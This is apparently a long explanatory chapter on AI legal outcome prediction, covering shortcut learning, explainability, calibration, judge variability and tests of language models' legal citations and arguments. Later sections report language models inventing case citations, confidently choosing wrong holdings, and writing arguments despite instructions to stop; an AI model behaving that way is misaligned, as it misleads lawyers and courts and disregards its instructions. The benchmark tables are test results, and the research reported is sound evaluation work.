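Half the applicants in the distance test were eligible, so a network that approved everyone would score 50 per cent. More data helped, but the choice of cases mattered more. A network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases learned the age and distance conditions far better than one trained on 50,000 mixed cases. On the original test, however, the network trained on mixed cases scored 99.8 per cent and the other 96.1, so a developer who compared them on that test alone would pick the wrong one.

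These networks could learn the age and distance conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, the networks learned both with around 99 per cent accuracy. In the full version, the other four conditions had made these two almost unnecessary for deciding cases correctly.

From this they developed a three-step test for any trained model:

1. Measure its ordinary accuracy, and continue only if that is high enough.
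2. Have someone who knows the law choose a condition and build cases in which that condition alone decides the result.
3. Check the model's answers on those cases.

Programmers test software in a similar way, by checking one component at a time against known answers. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it can test only the conditions that the expert thinks of.

Steging and colleagues also applied it to a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone who causes damage must pay for it. They reduced these rules to five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. One condition, imputability, is that the act can be attributed to the defendant, for instance because they were at fault. Networks with three hidden layers, trained on 500 cases, scored 98.2 per cent on an ordinary test and 91.5 per cent on a test of imputability alone.

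That second score is worse than it looks. Defendants had to pay in 87.5 per cent of the imputability cases, so a network that always made them pay would have scored 87.5 per cent. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly made the defendant pay in 87.5 per cent of the cases where the act was not imputable. The 91.5 per cent accuracy implies a smaller share, about 68 per cent, but on either figure the networks got most of these cases wrong.

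The training data help to explain why. Of the 912 possible cases in which the defendant owes nothing, only 16 have that outcome solely because imputability is missing. A training set of 500 contained 250 of the 912, so on average it included about four such cases. The network could therefore decide almost every training case correctly without learning imputability, the condition that protects a person who was not responsible for the damage.

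### What SHAP and LIME revealed

Developers often use feature attribution to try to find out what a model relies on. It gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output towards one answer or the other. LIME and SHAP are two of the most common methods.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights describe how the model behaves for cases close to the original. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. An input's score is the change in the output when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

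In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both methods to the benefit networks. One of their examples is an 84-year-old woman who meets all six conditions but missed one of her five contributions. The network correctly approved her, and the missed contribution was the only fact that noticeably counted against her, which makes sense.

They then averaged the SHAP scores over 500 cases. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases, sex and type of patient were not among the top 20 inputs, and distance scored no higher than the irrelevant facts, so anyone who knew the law could have seen that something was missing. For the network trained on 50,000 mixed cases, distance and type of patient both had high scores, as they should, but the network got only 64 per cent of the distance test right. The LIME results did not contradict the SHAP results in any of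 the 120 cases the researchers examined.

A high score for distance shows that distance affects the output, but not whether living far away helps people visiting out-patients and hurts people visiting in-patients, as the law requires. The scores could therefore be faithful to the network and still make unsound reasoning look sound. Someone who didn't know the law would have been even less likely to notice, because a list that leaves out distance can also look sensible.

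### Asking an expert about a few cases

An expert has to know the whole rule to build single-failure cases. It's easier to explain why one case came out as it did, and *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) presents a training method designed around such explanations. In its example, a bank gives credit to Mrs Brown, who is rich, has blond hair and doesn't pay regularly. A program might conclude that blond people get credit. If the bank's manager adds "because she is rich", the program must cover her case with a rule that mentions wealth.

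They tried this on Bench-Capon's benefit, and the team members who ran the experiment did not know the six conditions. They first ran a standard program that learns if-then rules, giving it no expert arguments. It produced six rules and got 99 per cent of the test cases right. Five were correct or nearly so, but the sixth would deny the benefit to everyone over 89. The program found no rule about distance and only one of the ten rules needed to cover every pair of missed contributions.

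Next, the researchers repeatedly picked the training case that the program most often got wrong and gave the program the expert's reason for the decision in that case. After seven cases were explained this way, the program got 719 of 720 test cases right. The rule about people over 89 was gone, and the program had rules for both in-patients and out-patients with nearly the right distance. Its contribution rules were better but still incomplete.

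The final rules also contained a mistake that the test could not reveal. They excluded everyone aged 59 or under but had no condition on sex, so a man of 62 who met the other conditions would be paid, although men don't qualify until 65. Možina and colleagues explain that every man between 60 and 65 in the training data also failed for some other reason. The program therefore never made an error that would have prompted a question about men's pension age. Asking an expert about errors can't supply a missing condition if its absence causes no errors in the available data.

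Even so, the method makes good use of an expert's time. The expert explained only seven of 1,680 cases, whereas CATO's builders had to analyse every case in its collection. Courts and benefit offices often write down their reasons anyway, and these could supply the explanations. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the training answers with random ones, accuracy was 92 per cent with the explanations and 89 per cent without. The seven explained cases kept their correct answers, which may account for some of that advantage.

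### How far the invented benefit resembles real law

The researchers chose how often applicants in these experiments fail several conditions at once, and the exact percentages depend on that choice. Bench-Capon thought real claims would look more like the single-failure cases because people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply, though he admitted that this assumes claimants understand the rules. Steging and colleagues consider the mixed cases more realistic because researchers control less about them, but neither side has data on real claims.

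Another objection is that legal conditions are rarely as sharp as an age limit. Bench-Capon also ran versions with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.

The mechanism is more likely than the percentages to carry over to real judgments. When several clues point to the same answer, a model can score well by using only some of them, and a test set with the same overlap won't show which ones it used. Real judgments contain many more clues than the 64 facts in the benefit cases, and some have nothing to do with the law.

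### Irrelevant clues in human rights cases

T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found an example of correct predictions made on the wrong grounds in a dataset of about 11,000 statements of fact from the Strasbourg court. Their BERT-based model had an F1 score of 81 out of 100 for predicting whether the court found a violation. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.

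The paragraph numbers were informative because of how the court lays out its decisions. About 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning that the court had rejected them on formal grounds without examining the complaint, but the dataset labelled them "no violation". The facts come earlier in these decisions, so the paragraphs containing them have lower numbers. Almost all of these decisions also begin with a standard sentence about who represented the applicant. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could flip a model's prediction.

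Retraining the model without paragraph numbers brought its score back to 83, so no one could have told from the ordinary score that the model had relied on them. To remove other clues, the researchers had a legal expert mark the words with no legal bearing in a list of predictive words. They then trained the model so that a second network could not recover those words, the length of the text or the country involved from the model's internal representation of the case.

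To see whether this helped, they compared the paragraphs that most influenced each version with those the expert considered relevant. The overlap was 30 per cent for the original model and 34 per cent after all the corrections, compared with 28 per cent for paragraphs chosen at random. Removing the known shortcuts increased the overlap slightly, but it did not make the model rely mainly on the paragraphs a lawyer would read.

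In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked the labels in the same dataset and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases marked "no violation" belonged in that category. They built a cleaner dataset and used two methods to extract the passages behind a model's predictions. The passages did well on tests of faithfulness, which check whether the model reaches the same answer from the passages alone and loses confidence without them. But they differed substantially from the passages that legal experts considered reasons for finding a violation. The explanations seem to have been faithful but not sound, though the experts compared only ten cases.

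*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) tested whether a model gave more weight to the paragraphs that the court later referred to in its ruling, and found almost no correlation. In a child custody case, the model correctly predicted that the applicant had received a fair trial. But of the two paragraphs that one explainability method ranked as most important, one supported that conclusion and the other contradicted it.

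Weak overlap with experts is not conclusive, because experts also disagree with each other about which passages matter. The experiment with paragraph numbers is stronger evidence, because lawyers agree that a paragraph's number does not affect anyone's rights.

Clues that reveal the outcome can be harder to recognise than a number. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, using summaries drawn from its judgments. They had a language model check 5,000 three-word phrases, and it flagged 200 that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A predictor trained on those 200 phrases alone had an F1 score of 56, compared with 62 for one trained on all 5,000 and about 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries. A new predictor trained without the 200 phrases still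 scored almost 62.

Watson and colleagues conclude that the predictor uses giveaway phrases when it can but also finds genuine legal signals without them. Its reliance on giveaways is uncertain because the list of phrases is rough. Two lawyers who reviewed a sample of 30 phrases agreed with each other on 73 per cent of them, and one agreed with the language model on only 53 per cent. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which may just name a type of wage claim. The score doesn't establish that the predictor finds genuine legal signals, as the Strasbourg model also recovered its score without learning to focus on the relevant paragraphs.

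### Claims that fail

A good overall score can also hide that a model predicts only one side's wins well. Predictors of Strasbourg decisions usually answer, for each article of the Convention, whether the court found a violation. A "no" can mean that the court rejected the claim or that nobody made it. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated these two cases. Their best simple models had an F1 score of 75 on successful claims and 10 on rejected ones, compared with 11 for random guessing on rejected claims. Of 842 rejected claims in the later experiment by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, a model recognised 87 and treated 580 as claims that nobody had made.

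A shortage of examples doesn't explain this. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the training data contained more rejected claims than successful ones, but two of the four model types that Valvoda and colleagues tested identified no rejected claims.

They suggest that the difficulty comes from distinguishing. Claimants rely on precedents in their favour, so a court that rejects a claim usually has to find a difference between the new case and those precedents. Successful claims tend to resemble earlier successful claims, while each rejected claim may fail because of a different detail. In *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, for example, the state placed children in foster care after their religious parents had caned them, and the parents complained that the removal violated their right to family life. An earlier case also involved religion, alleged abuse and state intervention,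 and there the court did find a violation. A lawyer would quickly see that in *Wetjen* the state was protecting children from their own parents, but the best simple models got the case wrong.

Valvoda and colleagues raised the score on rejected claims to 24 with a model that first predicts whether someone would make a claim and then whether it would succeed. This model got *Wetjen* right, but they don't think it learned anything about the law. It benefits from claims being easy to predict. Their explanation about distinguishing is still a hypothesis.

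### Changing one fact for a language model

The same kind of test works on current language models, which are much larger than the models in these Strasbourg experiments. For *JPO* (2026), legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the amount of a drug or the severity of an injury, so that the result should change. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, changed its answer as the law requires in 43 per cent of cases. Ordinary training on examples raised this to 61 per cent, and the paper's method, which trains the model to reason through the law in a fixed structure, raised it to 83 per cent.

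This large improvement suggests that training on reasons can make a model's verdicts depend more on the right facts. It does not show whether the written reasoning itself produces those verdicts. In the remaining 17 per cent of cases, a decisive fact changed and the model did not respond correctly. Amounts and injury grades are also easy to edit, while many legal disputes depend on facts that nobody can change by editing a single number.

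A researcher can also change a legally irrelevant fact and check that the verdict stays the same. *Judge AI* (2026) did this with the war crimes case that Spamann and Klöhn had given to human judges, varying how sympathetic one party appeared. Sympathy had influenced the judges but did not influence the language models. However, the test covered only one irrelevant fact and would not have caught a model that relied on paragraph numbers.

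## What can a prediction tell a judge who has to decide?

Suppose a predictor relies on the right facts and usually gets the result right. In 2018 a Dutch judge forecast that judges would soon have to explain why they depart from such predictions, and that those who departed too often would have a problem. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, asks whether it makes sense to expect this of judges. It does if a good predictor gives the normal decision for a case, which a judge should reject only in special circumstances. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that a good test score doesn't show that a predictor gives the normal decision.

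### From a test score to a single case

Their argument concerns the probability that a competent judge, picked at random and assigned to this case, would reach the predicted decision. Judges have good reason to want to know this probability. They have always looked at how colleagues decide similar cases, and if nearly all competent judges would rule one way, that ruling is presumably right.

The second recipient of trust property used the land as security for a loan. Suppose a predictor's output is that she will lose the land, and that 80 per cent of its "recipient loses" predictions on test cases were correct. That figure is the frequency of correct predictions in a finished set of cases.

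To apply a predictor's test score to future cases, the judge must assume that courts will keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the predictor got its test cases right for the right reasons. Any of these assumptions can fail. Moral and political opinions change, and courts get new judges. A good score can stop applying suddenly, as when H-BERT's dropped without explanation on the Strasbourg judgments of 2020.

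To apply the figure to this recipient, the judge must also assume that nothing else she knows about the case matters. Bex and Prakken illustrate this with an urn in which 80 per cent of the balls are red and 20 per cent are blue. If you know only that, it is rational to give the top ball an 80 per cent chance of being red. But if the person who filled the urn tells you that the blue balls went in last and that nobody has shaken it, sticking to 80 per cent would be irrational. Bex and Prakken suggest 20 per cent instead, though if the story is true, the top ball must be blue.

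A judge always knows more about a case than its predicted result. This judge knows about the loan. If hardly any recipients in the test cases had relied on their gifts, the 80 per cent figure would mostly describe people unlike the woman in front of her.

Average accuracy can also be misleading because a predictor may do much worse in hard cases than in clear ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 test cases are clear and 40 are hard. A predictor that gets every clear case right and half of the hard ones scores 80 per cent, although it does no better than a coin toss in the hard cases. The judge must study the facts and the law to find out which kind of case she has, and Bex and Prakken conclude that she can then just as well ignore the prediction.

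### Finer statistics and medical classifiers

Often nobody has any statistics on recipients who took out loans. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* discusses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule for such situations, which is to use the narrowest class of cases for which suitable statistics exist. By that rule, the judge should keep to 80 per cent until someone supplies a better figure. Bex and Prakken reply that she would then be treating the loan as irrelevant only because nobody has collected statistics on it. If she wants a probability, she should base it on everything she knows about the case.

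This reply depends on judges using their extra knowledge well. In Liu's experiment, the judges who knew about the bribe had more information than the others, and it misled them. Knowing more makes the 80 per cent figure a poor guide, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge's own estimate is better.

A developer could instead measure the predictor's accuracy separately for different types of case. Bex and Prakken think this is a good idea in theory, but choosing the types means deciding which facts matter legally, which is what builders of argument-based systems do. The groups of cases also soon become too small to give reliable figures.

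Another objection comes from medicine, where doctors consult software that recognises skin cancer if it has proved more accurate than they are. Bex and Prakken answer that the doctor and the software are doing the same task, and that a laboratory can settle who was right by examining the cells. They say a judge and an outcome predictor do different tasks, because the judge decides the case and the predictor estimates what a judge will decide. A prediction therefore counts as a success if it matches the court's decision, even when the court gets the law wrong.

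Prakken doesn't apply this objection to programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Such a program predicts an event outside the court, so its accuracy can be compared with a judge's.

### A calibrated model that reads the whole file

Many models output a probability for each case, as Blue J did with its 81 per cent forecast. Bex and Prakken object that such a number need not be related to how often the model is right. This is true of some models, but developers can test whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its predictions come true.

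Calibration can't confirm the probability for one case, because a court decides that case only once. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data can still prove a model wrong if its average prediction for a large group doesn't match what happened to the group. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that choosing the right group "is not actually a problem", since people can pick a method that is calibrated on the groups they care about.

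A judge needs a model that is calibrated on cases like hers, not just overall. If 80 per cent of the balls in the urn are red, someone who gives every ball an 80 per cent chance of being red will be perfectly calibrated once the urn is empty, but still wrong about the top ball. Calibrating a model on similar cases can be difficult because a legally important combination of facts may have only a handful of precedents.

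A model that read the whole file would remove much of the judge's advantage. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what would remain of it. The study used court data such as age, charge and criminal record to examine about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, the researchers built many simple models that fitted the decisions about equally well. In about 18 per cent of cases, all of these models failed to predict the magistrate's decision.

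The researchers read the paperwork in 100 of those cases. All involved an error in the records, charges in another county, or details the magistrate knew that were missing from the data. For example, two men faced the same category of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him without cash bail. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby, and the magistrate refused to release him without cash bail. A model that read the police account could have distinguished these cases, but it would still miss what comes out only at the hearing.

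The paperwork is weaker evidence of what caused the decisions. It contains the magistrates' own justifications, and a magistrate with another motive could have filled in the form the same way.

If a model did have all the information the judge has, and was well calibrated on similar cases, she could no longer dismiss its estimate of 80 per cent by saying that she knew more. The estimate would be a good guide to how her colleagues would rule, and if she was inclined to rule the other way, it would give her a reason to check her thinking. But it wouldn't show that her colleagues were right. It would also become less useful as judges came to rely on it, because the model would then be predicting the rulings of judges who follow its predictions.

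### Fewer mistakes in the long run

In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken suppose research has established that judges who always follow a predictor make fewer mistakes than judges who study each case. They see no principled reason against relying on the predictor if the aim is to minimise errors in the long run.

Bex and Prakken compare this to a bank deciding on loans. The bank wants to limit its total losses, so it can rationally rely on statistics about groups of customers, but a customer wants the bank to consider her own circumstances. They think that most legal procedures exist to do justice in the individual case, and that changing this would be a matter of legal policy.

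The contrast is less sharp in court than in a bank, because each mistake a court avoids also spares someone an injustice. The more serious obstacle is counting the mistakes. Someone would have to determine which decisions were legally wrong, and ordinary test data contain only what the courts decided. If every judge followed the predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent no matter how many of the decisions were wrong.

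### Deciding whether to settle

The difference between a predicted decision and a correct one matters much less to the parties than to a judge, because the parties have to accept whatever the court decides. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) note in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that most disputes settle before trial and that law firms have begun to use software to predict the outcome of lawsuits.

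Suppose an employee claims £50,000, and a trial would cost each side £10,000 that it can't recover. If she has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a trial would leave her with £25,000 on average, which is £35,000 minus her costs. The employer would pay £45,000 on average, which is £35,000 plus its costs. Both can therefore expect to do better by settling for any amount between £25,000 and £45,000 than by going to trial.

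Now suppose both sides are too optimistic. She puts her chance of winning at 95 per cent, so she won't accept less than £37,500. The employer puts her chance at 40 per cent, so it won't pay more than £30,000. They go to trial, although a forecast that both trusted could have led to a settlement.

Litigants also have information about their cases that a predictor lacks, so they shouldn't simply adopt its figure either. An insurer with thousands of similar claims is in a better position, because it can profit from knowing the overall frequency even if the figure is wrong for many individual claims. Prakken thinks predictions may be useful to litigants where the law depends on a stable set of features, there are enough data, and the system can discuss the case with the user.

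### What thousands of outcomes reveal

A written judgment gives the reasons for one result, but it can't show whether another judge would have decided the same case differently. Researchers need many outcomes to find that out, and a predictor can help analyse them.

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. The French Civil Code lists considerations such as the child's wishes, each parent's abilities and any violence between the parents, but it doesn't rank them. Zambrano used a language model to extract such facts from the judgments. He then trained 13 "specialist" models, each on one presiding judge's rulings, and a "generalist" model on the pooled rulings of many other judges.

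If judges were interchangeable, the generalist should predict a judge's rulings about as well as that judge's specialist. With random forests, the specialist did better for all 13 judges, by 0.2 to nearly 15 points. With two other methods, the specialist did better for 9 of the 13.

The models also relied on different facts. Practical matters, such as housing, work and distance from school, accounted for about 31 per cent of the weight in the model of a judge whom Zambrano calls Echevin, and about 9 per cent for one he calls Kochias. Parents appearing before Echevin would want to know that, but they couldn't learn it from the Civil Code or from a single judgment.

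These results suggest that the judge matters, but they don't isolate the judge's effect. Most of the judges sat in different cities, where the families and local practices may differ. Each judge's test set had only 62 to 165 rulings. Siblings often have separate rulings in the same case, so unless the split keeps families together, a specialist can be tested on a child after learning from a sibling's ruling. The generalist would not have that advantage. Some specialists also did better on another judge's cases than that judge's own model did. The random forest trained on rulings by the judge called Faubers scored 92 on Kochias's cases, while Kochias's own model scored 85.

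Zambrano also found that abuse, neglect and addiction had little influence on most of the models, and that removing these facts hardly changed the scores. This doesn't show that judges ignore abuse, because the extracted data recorded abuse by the father in only about 7 per cent of rulings and by the mother in about 2 per cent. A fact that matters in so few cases can have little effect on overall accuracy, as with the age condition in the invented pension benefit.

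Manchanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76 per cent of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers had first removed the decisions that their models of each magistrate couldn't explain, which probably makes the magistrates look more consistent with themselves than they are.

In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) found that a model's forecasts for UK Employment Tribunal cases changed when they switched the judge's identity and kept the case text the same. But including the judge's identity in a language model's input raised its F1 score only from 57 to 60. The text also came from finished judgments, so part of what the model learned may be how each judge writes.

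Such statistics can help a court administrator find unequal treatment, or help a lawyer try to get a case before a favourable judge. Sójka and colleagues say their profiles are for auditing courts, not for planning litigation. French law forbids reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano therefore replaced the names with dictionary words before linking them to any outcomes.

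### Do judges meet the standard themselves?

If outcomes depend on the judge, the realists may be right that written reasons are often rationalisations. The experiment by Spamann and Klöhn supports them. As *Judge AI* describes it, 31 US federal judges heard a simulated appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other he felt no remorse and ridiculed the court. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the other half one that supported overturning it. The judges were swayed by sympathy and, on average, gave the precedent little weight.

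Law students in a later experiment were more likely to follow the precedent and less affected by sympathy, and the language model GPT-4o's decisions were similar to theirs. *Judge AI* leaves open whether this makes the model a better or worse judge, since most people wouldn't consider the students qualified to be judges.

Appeal courts already expect judges to give sound reasons that a lawyer can check, so asking a program for such reasons holds it to the same standard. Asking it for a faithful explanation of how it reached its answer sets a higher standard, which may seem unfair because human judges don't report their own motives.

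There are reasons to hold predictors to a higher standard than judges. A judge's hidden prejudice affects the cases that judge hears, while a flaw in a predictor could affect every court that uses it. Researchers can also test a predictor by rerunning it as often as they like with one fact changed, whereas Zambrano notes that judges tend to take offence at the suggestion of such a test.

The main reply to the realists is that reasons have consequences whatever motive lay behind them. Bench-Capon points out in *Legal Cases* that machine learning classifies past decisions, whereas a court deciding a case makes a rule meant to constrain later decisions. Suppose the judge disgusted by the bribe sat in a common-law court, and his paragraph about the fleeing robbers became a precedent. When a popular shopkeeper later runs down a fleeing thief, the prosecution can cite that precedent, and a court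 bound by it must follow or distinguish it. The woman he convicted can also appeal against the rule. If the first court had announced only that a conviction was 80 per cent likely, neither defendant would have had a legal proposition to attack.

This reply depends on later judges taking precedents seriously. The study of 31 federal judges is some evidence that they don't always do so, but it is limited because it used a single simulated case before an international tribunal.

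Outcome statistics can also reveal some inconsistencies between judges that appeals miss. The Texas magistrates write down reasons for each bail decision, and a defence lawyer can challenge those reasons. But in cases where the defendant was 24 or younger, the models of two of the magistrates disagreed 94 per cent of the time. An appeal court could not discover that from one magistrate's reasons in one case.

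## Can language models write legal reasons that survive checking?

A language model can supply the reasons that a bare prediction lacks. If asked to decide the latch dispute, it will write a judgment within seconds, with citations, distinctions and a result. The losing party could then challenge its reasons, provided somebody can check them.

A reader checking a legal reason has to find out whether the cited case exists, whether the court said what is attributed to it, and whether the conclusion follows. Suppose a model's brief for the latch firm cites P1 for the point that a firm can reveal a design in negotiations and still keep its secret if the other side agreed not to disclose it. The brief concludes that the latch firm must win. That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody in P1 could work out the secret from the product.

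A reason can pass all three tests even if it played no part in producing the model's answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) cautions against treating a model's legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

### Cases that don't exist

A language model writes citations the way it writes everything else, by predicting plausible text, so it can cite cases that don't exist. Researchers call these hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026. Of these, 1,264 dated from 2026, and some involved judges' own orders. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed. It can't show how often models invent sources, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI.

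*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays. A mention counted as a hallucination if its name or number didn't match a real source, or if the quoted content contradicted the source. By this standard, 66.9 per cent of the precedents were hallucinations, but only 14.8 per cent of the statutes, so arguments from precedent are less likely to survive checking. One likely reason for the gap is that a country has far fewer statutes than decided cases, and people quote statutes far more often.

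Models do better when given the sources. OpenAI's o3 got 34.7 per cent of its mentions wrong when given only the exam question, and 22.8 per cent when also given sample answers and the relevant law. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. The hallucination rate was zero in several settings when GPT-5 wrote the answers, but it reached 46.6 per cent on general questions about European data protection law when the system used Llama 3 8B, a small, older model.

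However, Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently from one generation to the next. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

Invented cases are also the easiest fault to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. Texas has proposed that whoever signs a court filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

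### Real cases that say something else

Checking whether a cited case supports the point requires reading the case, not just looking up the citation. In 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a commercial legal research tool without confirming them.

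Demir tested whether models notice when the correct answer is missing from a list of options. American judges often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case decided, called its holding. Each item in the CaseHOLD dataset contains a passage with this statement removed and five possible holdings, one of which is the original. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 test items. In 1,670 of them, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer.

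In one of these items, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer only in hindsight, and cites a case in support. All six language models chose a holding about claims and remedies that a party had pursued too late. That holding fits the passage well but comes from a different case than the one the court cited.

The table also includes two "decision models", Jev and pplx-decider. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

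| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Picked a holding when none was correct | Answered "none" when the correct holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
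| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Accuracy on the original test is a poor guide to how a model behaves when the right answer is missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider score almost the same on that test, but pplx-decider picks a wrong holding much more often when there is no right one. Jev makes this mistake least often, but it also rejects a quarter of the correct holdings. A model can always avoid wrong citations by refusing to answer, so anyone buying such a tool needs to know both how often it picks a wrong holding when there is no right one and how often it rejects a correct one.

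A model's stated confidence doesn't help much by itself. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna's average confidence in its wrong picks was 91 out of 100. A second model works better as a check. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items, but the share of items sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Most lawyers would probably accept that, since an unnecessary check takes some time and a wrong citation can get them sanctioned.

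These results come from fast, cheap models that ran on low reasoning settings and couldn't open the cited case. A stronger model that read the case would probably make far fewer mistakes. But legal practice involves problems that the test leaves out, such as a holding that a later court has overruled.

Language models may guess because developers grade them on tests that count only right answers, where a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. They took 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and built versions without the passage containing the answer, so that the better response was to decline to answer.

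On a general benchmark of this kind, ordinary models were barely better than chance at recognising which of two answers the documents supported better. Training on pairs of better and worse answers improved scores on the legal questions by up to 25.6 percentage points. Developers therefore seem able to train away at least part of the failure to decline, although another language model had decided which answers were better.

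### Three-ply arguments from given factors

A model that misreads a case will also argue badly from it, so researchers working with Kevin Ashley at Pittsburgh test argument separately by giving models cases already coded in CATO's factors.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models a new trade secrets dispute and two precedents and asked for a three-ply argument of the kind HYPO wrote. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and a program compared them with the real ones. (The "faithfulness" in the title means sticking to the supplied cases, not reporting what produced the output.) They used two scores:

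accuracy = 1 − (invented factors / all factors in the three cases)

use of factors = correctly mentioned factors / all factors in the three cases

In the latch dispute, N has three factors, P1 has three and P2 has four, for a total of ten. The full exchange between the latch firm and the manufacturer uses all ten, so it would score 100 per cent on both measures. If a model also wrote that the latch firm had taken security measures, its accuracy would drop to 90 per cent.

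The models scored above 90 per cent for accuracy when an argument was possible. But one invented factor can change the whole argument, as inventing security measures would in the latch dispute.

The models also often left out relevant factors. Omitted factors are harder to notice than invented ones, because everything in the argument is true. If the brief omits the fact that engineers can work out the latch from the product, P1 looks like a much better precedent for the latch firm than it is.

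In the hardest test, the new dispute had no factors in common with the precedents. The models had instructions to stop if that happened, but most wrote an argument anyway. HYPO could not make this mistake, because it retrieves only cases that share at least one dimension with the new one.

### Finding the differences that matter

Writing a good response also requires knowing which differences between two cases are worth raising. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) calls a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other side can't play it down. The manufacturer distinguishes P1 on two grounds, but only the reverse-engineering is significant.

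They gave six models pairs of cases with four factors each, along with CATO's hierarchy of factors and the rules for using it. There were 253 items for each of three tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| List all the distinctions | Every model got 100% |
| Decide whether one given distinction can be emphasised or played down | 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92% (GPT-5) among reasoning models |
| List all the significant distinctions | 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 34% (Qwen3-235B) among reasoning models |

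The reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Without this step, Qwen3-235B got 30 per cent on the middle task and nothing right on the last.

In the last task, one wrong factor makes the whole answer wrong, but this strict marking doesn't fully explain the low scores. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 92 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right about half the time (0.92<sup>8</sup> is 0.51). GPT-5 scored no better than 34 per cent.

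In one example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated a distinction as significant because it missed another factor that supported the same conclusion by a different route through the hierarchy. An opponent could have used that factor to play the distinction down.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models reasoned at greater length when they got the answer wrong. On the middle task, GPT-5's reasoning was 45 per cent longer for wrong answers than for right ones. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because hard items would lead to both longer reasoning and more errors in any case.

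All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, in the tradition of CATO, produced the answer key, so someone who already has the factors and the hierarchy can find the significant distinctions without a language model. They might need one only to read the cases.

### Old cases that nobody has coded

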